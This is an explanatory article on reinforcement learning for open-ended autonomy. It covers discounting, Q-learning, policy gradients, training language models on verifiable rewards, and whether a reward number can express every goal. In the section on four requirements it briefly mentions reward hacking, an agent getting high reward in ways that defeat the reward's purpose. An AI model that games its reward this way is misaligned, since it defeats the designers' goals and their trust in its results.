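# Learning autonomous decision policies from success and failure in open-ended environments

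## The learning loop and what open-ended autonomy would require

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, meaning a program or robot that acts on its surroundings, learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent tries things, receives a number after each action, and shifts towards behaviour that brings in higher numbers, without being shown the right action for each situation. Engineers have used this method to build programs that beat the best human players at Go, and robots that walk and handle objects. In nearly every case, people chose the task in advance and arranged the training around it. A harder, unsettled question is whether the same kind of learning can produce an agent that keeps finding and reaching goals in a world with no fixed list of tasks.

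The idea of learning from success and failure comes from the study of animals. In the 1930s, behaviourist psychologists such as B. F. Skinner explained learning through reward, with an action becoming more frequent when it brings food. In the 1950s Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program that improved by playing against itself, and from the 1980s Richard Sutton, Andrew Barto and others gave trial-and-error learning its present mathematical form. Deep reinforcement learning, which stores the learned behaviour in a large neural network, followed in the 2010s. Its best-known product is AlphaGo, the Go program that Google DeepMind presented in 2016. The ambition to build machines that never finish learning is also old. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) trace the use of "open-ended" to describe intelligent machines back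 to 1969, when an author named Reader argued that a machine could keep imitating the human intellect only if it was itself open-ended.

### One robot, one loop

The learning loop can be illustrated with a robot that gathers fallen apples in an orchard and recharges its battery at a dock. At every step, the robot takes in an observation (a camera image and the battery level) and picks an action, which can be to search, wait, or drive to the dock. The situation then changes slightly, perhaps with one more apple in the basket and usually with less charge in the battery. Finally, the robot receives a reward, a number that scores what just happened. It gets +1 for an apple and a penalty of −10 if the battery dies and somebody has to carry the robot home. Then the loop starts again. *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, uses a similar robot that collects empty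 cans. That robot can search, wait for someone to bring a can, or go home to recharge, and it needs rescuing if its battery runs out.

People usually write the *reward function*, the rule that turns what happened into a reward. The *policy* is the learned rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. An untrained robot might search with probability 0.9 whatever its battery level. Learning changes these probabilities until the robot searches when its battery is full and heads for the dock when the battery is low.

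A policy that grabbed the largest immediate reward would do badly, because the bill for searching arrives later. The learner therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the next action, r₂ is the reward after that, and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Because outcomes depend partly on chance, the formal objective is the expected return, which is an average over everything that could happen under the policy.

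Suppose the battery is nearly flat. If the robot keeps searching, it finds two apples and then runs out of power, which gives rewards of +1, +1 and −10 and ends the run. If it drives to the dock, it gets no reward for two steps and then collects one apple a step for five steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, searching has a return of 1 + 0.9 − 8.1 = −6.2 and recharging has a return of about 3.3, so recharging is better. With γ = 0.3, searching has a return of 0.4 and recharging about 0.13, so the better policy is to run the battery flat, even though the orchard and the rewards are the same. The choice of discount factor therefore determines how far ahead the consequences of an action count. Even at γ = 0.99, a reward delayed by 100 steps keeps only about 37% of its weight, and one delayed by 1,000 steps keeps practically none.

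Apples come often, so the robot is rewarded often. If its only reward came at the end of the season, for a full barn, that would be a *sparse reward*, and the robot would have to work out which of many thousands of actions had earned it. Designers often add more frequent rewards along the way. *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs* (Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco, 2026) describes a problem with these added rewards in team combat games. A reward for each eliminated opponent helps a beginner to explore, but earning it does not always coincide with winning.

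The robot also has to divide its time between *exploitation*, returning to a tree it knows to be good, and *exploration*, trying the far corner, where it may find a better tree or fall into a ditch. A common compromise is to take the best-known action most of the time and a random one occasionally. Exploration does little lasting harm as long as training comes in *episodes*, runs from a starting state to an end, after which a person or a program resets the environment. Resetting a simulation takes almost no effort, but in an orchard a person has to do it by hand.

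### Acting alone, learning alone and choosing goals

People use the word "autonomous" for at least three abilities, and an agent can have one without the others.

In engineering, autonomy ordinarily means acting without supervision. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of competing definitions, describe it as the ability to operate independently of human intervention or guidance. A thermostat has this ability, and so does an orchard robot whose makers froze its policy at the factory, though neither learns. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design decision distinct from capability, and grade it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A very capable agent can therefore still wait for approval at every turn. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in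 operation.

Learning without supervision is a stronger property, and much of reinforcement learning lacks it. In *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021) drew attention to the often overlooked work of resetting the environment between trials. Standard algorithms run thousands or millions of trials, each of which needs a reset. Typical set-ups provide one every 100 to 1,000 steps, so the agent is on its own for a few seconds or minutes. Sharma and colleagues suggest that in the real world, one intervention every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps, or every few hours to few days, might be reasonable. A robot learning to close a door then has to learn to open it too, so that it can keep practising. When they reduced the resets in simulated tasks, standard methods struggled, as did methods designed for this situation, and the agents often got stuck in one part of the environment.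 The agents also still depended on a reward function written by a person.

*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) notes that philosophers use "autonomy", from the Greek for giving oneself the law, to mean choosing one's own goals. The paper adopts a scale that Zeigler proposed in 1990. A system at the lowest level achieves objectives that others set, a system at the middle level adapts to changes in its environment, and a system at the top level develops its own objectives. *A Perspective on Lifelong Open-Ended Learning Autonomy for Robotics through Cognitive Architectures* (Romero, Bellas and Duro, 2023) presents a finer scale for robots. At level 0 the robot pursues one goal from its designer, at level 1 it selects among several, and at level 2 it also invents sub-goals. The robot discovers goals only at level 3, where the designer knew neither the goals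 nor the surroundings in advance. Romero and colleagues examined fifteen cognitive architectures, which are software designs that combine memory, learning and motivation. Only two, GRAIL and IMPACT, had a motivational system that might suit level 3.

Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, describes a robotics competition that offers one way to test for this ability. In the first phase, a simulated arm with a camera and gripper interacts with some objects without any goal or reward from the organisers. The organisers then have it recreate particular arrangements of the objects. The score measures how useful the self-directed practice was, but only for the tasks the organisers chose.

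An agent can choose its own goals and still be influenced by people. Sigaud and colleagues distinguish *autotelic* agents, which generate their goals entirely from within, from *teachable* ones, whose goals other agents or people can influence. Adewumi and colleagues reserve the phrase "fully autonomous" for a system that develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight, and they oppose that combination. *Open-ended autonomy* is the ability to keep choosing and reaching worthwhile goals in an open-ended environment without people supplying every goal, though a teacher may still influence some of them.

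### What makes an environment open-ended

An *open-ended environment* keeps offering new things to learn and has no final task. Scientific research seems to meet both conditions, while a single chess puzzle meets neither. The first condition has proved hard to define precisely.

Sigaud and colleagues start by defining open-endedness in terms of novelty alone. An observer considers a process open-ended if, at any time, the process will later generate something new from that observer's perspective. The process must therefore generate infinitely many distinct things. They acknowledge that this definition includes some dull cases, such as an endless series of goals to count to ever larger numbers or to drive at speeds ever closer to the robot's maximum. But it does distinguish novelty from mere change. A robot that forgets what it has learned would have to keep relearning an orchard that alternates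 between summer and winter, even though nothing in the orchard is new after the first year.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add a further condition. In their scheme a system produces a sequence of artifacts, which might be aircraft designs, research papers or the successive policies of an agent in training. An observer studies the artifacts so far and tries to predict later ones. Write ℓ(t, T) for the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t, and E for an average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if both of these hold:

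- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. If the observer stops learning at time t, something harder to predict always lies ahead.
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history makes a given later artifact easier to predict.

Random static on a television is learnable, but it soon stops being novel because an observer who has learned its statistics has nothing left to learn. If the television instead keeps switching to unrelated channels, it stays novel but is not learnable, because earlier channels carry no information about the next.

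Whether a system is open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. AlphaGo's successive policies surprised strong human players, who could also learn from them, so the system was open-ended for those players, but it would not be for an oracle that already knew perfect play. AdA, a DeepMind agent that trained on a space of 25 billion task variants in a simulated 3D world, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training and then began to level off. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended. By the same reasoning, a language model trained on a fixed body of text is not open-ended for an observer who can model that text, even if it seems inexhaustible to someone with an ordinary memory.

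In June 2026 Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, objected that novelty and learnability do not show whether an agent is getting better at anything. An orchard robot could drive in ever more elaborate patterns, each a fine object of study, and never touch an apple. Their alternative counts only information that pays. They work with *bandits*, the simplest reinforcement learning problems, in which the agent faces the same choice again and again and no choice affects what is on offer later. For any level ρ of expected reward, they define the *bit-equivalent* as the least information about the environment that an agent needs in order to earn it:

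B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing an action A whose expected reward is at least ρ

θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and the mutual information I(θ; A) measures how closely the choice of action tracks those facts. The expected reward at each step has a bit-equivalent. The environment is open-ended if some agent can make the average of these bit-equivalents over its first T steps grow at least in proportion to T.

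This is a severe test. If the robot merely picks one of eight trees each morning, naming the best tree takes three bits, and no level of reward can ever require more. So no bandit with a finite list of options is open-ended. An infinite row of trees with unrelated yields barely helps, since the average then grows no faster than the logarithm of T. To get an environment that passes, Zhu and Van Roy had to construct one. Imagine an endless row of switches. Each switch adds a fixed but unknown amount to the reward while it is on. The average amount is −1, and only about one switch in six is worth turning on. An agent that learns about more and more switches can earn more and more, and every gain costs fresh information. (Rewards need not grow without limit: a version that pays only 0 or 1 passes as well.)

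Thompson sampling is a standard method in which the agent draws a guess from its current beliefs and acts as if the guess were true. In the switches example, it turns on too many untested switches, and its expected reward falls without limit as it considers more of them. But an agent limited to a fixed number of switches runs out of things to learn. Zhu and Van Roy therefore widen the set gradually, which keeps giving the agent something new to learn without giving it too much at once.

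These proposals differ in how they treat usefulness. Hughes and colleagues' definition applies to almost any system, from evolution to a research laboratory, but it accounts for usefulness only through the observer's choice of what to predict. Zhu and Van Roy's definition needs no observer and ties learning to performance, but it takes the reward function as given and, as they acknowledge, doesn't cover environments that have states or that change. It excludes the orchard robot because a battery level is a state, and a bandit has no state that can be depleted. Neither definition requires an agent that picks its own goals, so an environment could satisfy both without containing any open-ended autonomy.

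### Four requirements

One way to find out what the orchard robot would need to carry on by itself is to list what people do for it in ordinary training, and then take that help away.

People tell the robot when it has done well. Without them, it needs a usable signal of success, even for goals that nobody foresaw. Some signals are of little use. Pantè and colleagues describe a battle in the video game StarCraft in which a team of agents gained a clear advantage in numbers, then lost to a single remaining enemy. The team's win rate was 0%, the same as a hopeless team's. A model that was shown the video recommended more training on the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%. A signal may also invite reward hacking, where the agent gets a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A single number may be unable to represent every goal. Where the world gives no reward, the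 signal may have to come from the agent's own curiosity.

People choose the robot's next task. Without them, it would need a supply of new problems that are neither too easy nor too hard for its current skill. Hughes and colleagues attribute AdA's plateau to the limited richness of its tasks and the limited size of its neural network. They expect POET, a program that evolves obstacle courses alongside the agents that cross them, to plateau too once its agents can handle every terrain the program can describe. Even an agent that generates its own goals may keep drawing them from the same small set forever, as Sigaud and colleagues note.

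People retrain the robot when its environment changes. To manage without them, it needs *continued learning under change*, for example when the owner moves the dock, old trees die or a wet autumn turns the paths to mud. It must also keep its old skills while it gains new ones, a property that Sigaud and colleagues call lifelong learning. For a learner that never leaves training, Sharma and colleagues propose measuring average reward over the agent's whole lifetime. Each slow recovery after a change lowers this average, but would not show up in a test of the finished policy.

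Without people to fetch it when it breaks down, the robot also needs *survival of its own mistakes*. An agent that could undo any step would never get stuck, but many steps can't be undone. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that pushes an object beyond its own reach. Their framework lets the agent request help in such cases, which is sensible engineering but makes it depend on a person again. In the orchard, the −10 penalty for a flat battery was bearable only because somebody came with the wheelbarrow. If nobody comes, the robot loses every apple it would have gathered and everything it would have learned. The undiscovered trees are in the far corner, where the battery is also most likely to run out, so the search for new problems conflicts with the need to survive mistakes.

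## How rewards and penalties change a policy

After each action the orchard robot receives a number, which a learning algorithm has to turn into a change in behaviour. One simple method is to change the policy slightly at random and see whether the results improve. Bhatia and Banerjee (2026), in *Watch a Brain Learn*, apply this method to a simulated creature with four neurons and three adjustable numbers. Before each attempt to steer towards a light, the program nudges the three numbers at random. If the attempt goes better than earlier ones, the program shifts the numbers in the direction of the nudge, and if it goes worse, it shifts them the other way. After 500 attempts the creature rushes towards the light but doesn't stop when it gets there, and after 2,000 it follows the light closely.

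Adjusting three numbers this way takes a lot of practice, and a large neural network has billions. Most reinforcement learning methods therefore learn more from each reward, using it either to estimate how good each action is or to calculate which changes to the numbers would make a good action more likely.

### Estimating the value of actions

*Q-learning* keeps an estimate, written Q(s, a), of the return the robot can expect if it takes action a in situation s and acts as well as possible from then on. After every step it corrects the estimate a little:

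new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + discounted value of the best next action − old estimate)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α (alpha) is the step size, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next situation, and "max" picks the action a′ with the highest estimate there. The term in brackets is the difference between the outcome and the estimate.

Suppose the battery is low, the estimates are 4 for searching and 3.3 for driving to the dock, and α is 0.1. The robot searches, the battery dies, and the run ends with a penalty of −10. The estimate for searching falls to 4 + 0.1 × (−10 − 4) = 2.6. Driving to the dock now has the higher estimate, so a robot that usually takes the highest-rated action will usually recharge when its battery is low. If there are too many situations to list in a table, as with camera images, a neural network can produce the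 estimates.

Successes and failures spread differently under this rule. More breakdowns would further lower the estimate for searching, but not the estimates for earlier situations, because the formula uses only the best next action, which is now going to the dock. But if the robot finds a quicker route to the dock, every situation that leads to a low battery gradually gains value. The rule also values each situation as if the robot will always take the best action afterwards, so it ignores the risk that the robot will run its battery flat while exploring at random.

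### Adjusting the probabilities directly

A *policy gradient* method adjusts the policy's own numbers, its parameters θ (theta), without needing to rate every action:

change in parameters = step size × (return − baseline) × direction that makes the chosen action more likely

θ ← θ + α (G − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. G is the return that followed the action.

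The *baseline* b is typically the agent's average return. Suppose the robot averages three apples a trip and comes back with two. Without a baseline, the return of 2 is positive, so the update makes the robot's actions on that trip more likely, even though the trip was poor. With b = 3, the difference is −1, and the update makes them less likely. Researchers call this difference the *advantage*. The same two apples would count as a success for a beginner that averages one. As long as b does not depend on the action chosen, subtracting it makes the updates much less noisy without changing the average update, because the action probabilities always add up to 1 and the baseline's effects on the different actions cancel out.

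### One success against one failure

Imagine 100 trees, with the robot equally likely to visit each. A *softmax* policy gives every action a score h and turns the scores into probabilities:

π(a) = e^h(a) / (the sum of e^h over all actions)

In one policy-gradient step of size 1 with no baseline, a reward of +1 raises the chosen tree's score by 1 − 0.01 = 0.99 and lowers every other score by 0.01. A reward of −1 lowers the chosen tree's score by 0.99 and raises every other score by 0.01.

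| | Chosen tree | Each of the other 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 1% | 1% |
| After a reward of +1 | 2.67% | 0.983% |
| After a reward of −1 | 0.37% | 1.006% |

Rewarding a success nearly triples the probability of choosing a tree that bears fruit. Penalizing a failure reduces the probability of choosing an empty tree by a similar factor, but spreads the freed probability over the 99 other trees, raising each one's probability by only about 0.6% of its previous value. The robot therefore learns almost nothing about where to go instead. If exactly one of the 100 trees bears fruit, finding it provides log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information, while finding an empty tree provides about 0.015 bits, roughly 450 times less.

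The rarity of success matters here. If failure were rare instead, with 99 safe paths and one that ended in a ditch, an agent could locate the ditch from a single fall but would learn very little from a safe trip.

A penalty is also more useful when the policy already favours a few alternatives. Suppose it gives three actions probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the first one fails. The same step changes them to about 30%, 59% and 11%. Nearly all the probability taken from the first action goes to the second, which helps if the second is right.

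### Which action earned the reward

*Credit assignment* means working out which of a task's many actions deserve credit or blame. If the robot makes 999 sensible choices and one that flattens its battery, a basic policy gradient that scores the whole run with one number makes all 1,000 choices less likely. Over many runs, the sensible choices also appear in successes, so the errors average out, but this takes more runs for longer tasks. Q-learning can be slow when the only reward comes at the end, because the first success changes only the estimate for the last step, the next success can change the estimate for the step before it, and so on. Designers speed this up with versions that pass a reward back over many steps at once or replay stored experience. In policy-gradient methods, a second network that predicts the return from each situation can serve as the baseline, and its predictions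 show roughly where a run started to go wrong.

A sparse reward, given only when the agent completes the task, can't improve the policy until the agent has succeeded at least once. If a task needs ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, a random policy succeeds about once in a million attempts. Almost all of the agent's experience is then failure, and the agent can't tell which choices were wrong. Extra rewards along the way would help, but the designer would need to know the correct choices.

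### Training language models on checkable answers

Since 2024, much of the research on these questions has moved to language models. A language model is also a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next *token* (a word or part of one). In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model writes a solution and a program checks it, by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running the model's code against tests. A correct solution typically earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, made the method famous.

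Many of these systems use *group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, which gets its baseline from the model's other attempts at the same problem. The model attempts each problem several times, and attempt i receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets about +2.65 and each wrong one gets about −0.38. If seven are correct, each gets about +0.38 and the one failure gets about −2.65. The rarer outcome thus has more weight per attempt. But every token in an attempt shares the attempt's score, so, as *Learning from Failures* (2026) points out, a solution with one slip in the last line gets the same penalty as one that was wrong from the start. *CoRPO* (2025) describes a different problem with graded scores. When nearly every attempt is bad, a wrong answer can score above the group's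 average, and the update then reinforces it.

If every attempt fails, the average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that with 16 attempts, about 0.3% of groups fail completely when each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and 18.5% do when the chance is 10%. The same formula gives 85% when the chance is 1%. The model also learns nothing from groups in which every attempt succeeds. According to *DRIFT* (2026), with eight attempts at least 83.2% of groups give a usable signal if the success rate is between 20% and 80%. The method therefore works best on problems of medium difficulty and gives little signal on those the model cannot yet solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an optimization dead zone.

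### Learning from failures alone

Language models can learn from penalties alone, although the 100-tree example suggests that an agent could hardly do so. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, on 7,500 competition problems from the MATH collection. One copy learned only from its correct attempts and another only from its wrong ones. They measured *pass@k*, the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, on MATH's test problems and on AIME 2025, a harder exam for American school pupils.

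| Training signal | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, successes at one tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Penalties alone produced nearly all of the gain in first-try accuracy on MATH, without the drop in accuracy at 256 attempts that rewards alone caused. The AIME figures are less reliable because the exam has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

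The explanation is that the model's earlier training on text has already concentrated the probability on a few plausible next tokens. As with the 50–40–10 policy, a penalty therefore pushes the model towards its second choice. Tokens that are almost certain, such as those that grammar requires, hardly move, because the change in a token's score shrinks as its probability approaches 1. The penalties for a mistake also stop once the model stops making it. A reinforced solution, by contrast, comes up more often, earns more reward, and crowds out other correct solutions. Zhu and colleagues conclude that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge rather than teach it new behaviour. There is no reason to expect the same benefit for an orchard robot without such earlier training.

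Failures may also be the more reliable signal. A program that fails a test is certainly wrong, but one that passes may still have errors the tests missed. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among programs from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that passed the public tests, about 21% were wrong on one set of coding problems and about 65% on another. The paper's method penalises rejected answers without directly rewarding accepted ones. It scales the penalties by the share of accepted answers in each group, so a group in which every answer fails has no effect. Averaged over five benchmarks, pass@16 rose from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% for GRPO using the same imperfect checks. An 8-billion-parameter model gained slightly more.

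### Does the training add abilities?

The drop at 256 attempts in the successes-only row is part of a larger dispute that began with Yue, Chen and colleagues' *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared open models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual puzzles before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with a single attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In a training run by Yue, Chen and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

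Lucky guesses could have inflated the base models' scores, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on the hardest problems that a base model had solved in a set of school arithmetic questions. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution was sound. They concluded that training with rewards makes a model more reliable at what it could already do but narrows the range of problems it can solve. By contrast, *distillation*, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger model, improved results at every number of attempts.

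Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept the decline but dispute what it means. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 is already close to 100%. More training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can make the model lose alternative solutions. Most updates in a standard run go to such problems. Over the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on hard benchmarks.

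Such training consists entirely of penalties, and it uses the groups that Xu and colleagues exclude because they give no direction. Xu and colleagues wanted good results within 16 attempts and had unreliable checks, whereas Chen and colleagues had reliable answers and looked at results over 256 attempts, where even a tiny rise in the chance of success is detectable.

A model can also gain some abilities while losing others. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on problems it found hard. Its pass@128 on olympiad problems rose from 68.8% to 69.9%, whereas training on easy problems cut it to 66.4%. Longer training on the hard problems lowered the model's overall score because it was forgetting easy ones, but its score on problems the base model had never solved kept rising. In a much smaller model, Bangera and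 Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, saw no narrowing: pass@256 on arithmetic rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. That gain is only about three problems out of 128, and their first measurement came 200 steps into training. They also found that the model's internal traces of arithmetic errors stayed the same throughout training, and they side with Yue and colleagues.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "new". A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all 256 attempts in a batch about 77% of the time. If training raises its success rate to 10%, one researcher can say that the model learned to solve the problem, and another can say that it always could. Either way, the increase from 0.1% to 10% matters a great deal for an agent that gets one try.

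Tasks built to lie outside a model's experience give a clearer test, and the results depend on what the model starts with. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used families of artificial programming problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it had. After a long period of training with almost no reward, accuracy jumped to nearly 100%, which is hard to explain as sharpening alone. In *OMEGA* (2025), training raised accuracy on one type of geometry problem by nearly 70 percentage points, from 13%, but accuracy stayed near zero in most cases on problems that called for a different strategy. A controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), found real gains at 128 attempts per problem only when earlier training had left room for improvement and the problems were difficult but not out of reach.

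Combining old skills may be the most promising way for a model to learn new ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined problems in pairs, so that solving the second required the answer to the first. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 69.4% on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after ordinary training. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning helped a model solve longer chains only if it had first studied worked examples with two parts. Without those examples, the model made no progress, even though it had every separate skill. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that teaching the separate skills first was enough, so it is still unclear how much a model must be taught before reinforcement learning.

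Cai and colleagues deliberately gave the model a head start. In each of three rounds, they showed it a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems at or beyond the edge of its ability, then returned to reinforcement learning. Pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The gain cannot be credited to reward alone, but it shows that a small amount of outside help can help a model that has stopped improving.

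*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that, in principle, this kind of training cannot reach an answer whose starting probability is zero. A softmax policy never gives any action zero probability, so in practice the limit is the number of attempts that can be run. If one attempt in a million succeeds and each group contains eight attempts, it would take about 125,000 groups to produce a single correct answer. Practice on easier problems that share some of the same steps can reduce that number.

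## Whether one reward number can express every goal

The learning methods described so far require someone to turn the goal into a numerical reward before learning starts. The orchard robot gets +1 for an apple, and a language model gets 1 for a correct answer. If some goals can't be expressed as numbers, an agent that learns from rewards can't be trained to pursue them, however good its algorithm is.

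### Two hypotheses about reward

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, from 2004, holds that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward, that the agent receives at each step.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed the *reward-is-enough hypothesis* that the abilities that make up intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill, arise in the service of maximising reward. One example is a squirrel whose only reward is relief from hunger. To earn it, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and bluff other squirrels that might steal them. The paper also proposed that in a rich enough world, many different simple rewards would produce much the same abilities, even +1 for each round pebble collected. This is a stronger claim than saying that a designer could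 produce perception directly by rewarding an agent for every object it identifies correctly.

Neither hypothesis implies the other. Rewards might express every goal without any learner becoming intelligent by pursuing them. Reducing hunger might also be enough to make a squirrel intelligent even if no single number can express a goal such as justice. Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, two of the four people who wrote *Reward is enough*, also co-wrote a paper the same year proving that the usual kind of reward function can't express some tasks.

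### Five conditions on a goal

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out which goals Sutton's claim holds for. They treat a goal as preferences over *histories*, which are records of what the agent observed and did, and over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. They also require the reward to be *Markov*, meaning that it depends only on the latest step. They proved that a Markov reward function, with suitable discounting, can reproduce the preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice.

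*Completeness* requires that, for every pair of histories, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose the orchard's owner wants to harvest apples and protect nesting birds, but has no view on whether one more crate of apples is worth losing one nest. Having no view is different from being indifferent, because an indifferent owner would choose the crate if it held one extra apple.

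*Transitivity* rules out circular preferences, which three siblings who own the orchard together could produce by voting. If they rank three harvest plans ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and no assignment of one number to each plan can match that order.

*Independence* means that if one plan is better than another, it stays better when both have the same chance of being replaced by the same third outcome. A limit on average risk breaks this condition. Suppose the owner wants as many apples as possible with at most a 10% chance of a breakdown. The near trees yield 5 apples without risk, and the far trees yield 20 on average with a 20% risk, so only the near trees are allowed. If a coin toss decides whether the robot goes out at all, the far plan yields 10 apples on average with a 10% risk, which is within the limit, while the near plan yields 2.5. The owner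 now prefers the far plan, even though the coin toss affects both plans equally.

*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. An owner who puts safety strictly first violates this condition. For this owner, 1,000 apples are better than one, and one apple is better than injuring a child, but no risk of injury, however small, is worth taking for 999 extra apples. A large penalty only approximates this goal. If the penalty for an injury is −1,000,000 and the robot can gain at most 10,000 apples, it will never accept an extra risk above 1%, but it will accept a one-in-a-million risk for two more apples.

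*Temporal γ-indifference* is the condition that Bowling and colleagues added. Let u be the value of a history, t a single step, and A and B two ways in which things could continue after it:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

The step t may shrink the difference between A and B, by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1, but it can't reverse the preference. A goal of visiting both sides of the orchard breaks this condition. After a trip to the east side, the west is the better place to go next, and after a trip to the west side, the east is better. (The theorem is generous in letting the discount vary from step to step. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses one fixed discount factor, which can express fewer goals.)

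A goal that violates only temporal γ-indifference can still be expressed as a reward if the agent has memory. Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity are enough to give every whole history a score, and the designer could reward the agent at each step with the change in that score. The agent needs memory because this reward might depend on the entire past. For example, a cautious owner might value a crop at the square root of the number of apples, and so prefer a certain 49 apples, valued at 7, to a coin toss between 0 and 100, valued at 5 on average. Each further apple adds less value, so its reward depends on how many came before, which a robot can track with a counter. Memory cannot repair the 10% limit on breakdowns, because that limit violates independence.

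### A task with no Markov reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), which Singh and Precup co-wrote, starts instead with a designer, Alice, who wants to convey a task to a learner, Bob. The task may be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of histories. The paper proves that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward function can convey.

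One of their examples, with two situations and two actions, can be set in the orchard. The robot spends the morning in the east field and the afternoon in the west field, and picks either red or green apples in each. The owner wants red apples from one field and green from the other, and doesn't mind which field supplies which. Let a and b be the rewards for picking red and green in the east, and c and d the rewards for red and green in the west, after any discount.

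| Morning, afternoon | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Red, green | Yes | a + d |
| Green, red | Yes | b + c |
| Red, red | No | a + c |
| Green, green | No | b + d |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to a + b + c + d, and so do those of the two unacceptable ones. Therefore, no numbers the designer chooses can give both acceptable policies higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

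Memory again solves the problem. If the robot's situation in the afternoon includes the colour it picked in the morning, the designer can reward a contrast. Bowling and colleagues note that Abel and others later resolved the example this way. But memory makes learning harder. A reward that depends on which of 20 trees the robot has already visited splits every situation into about a million versions (2²⁰), and the robot may have to learn what to do in each.

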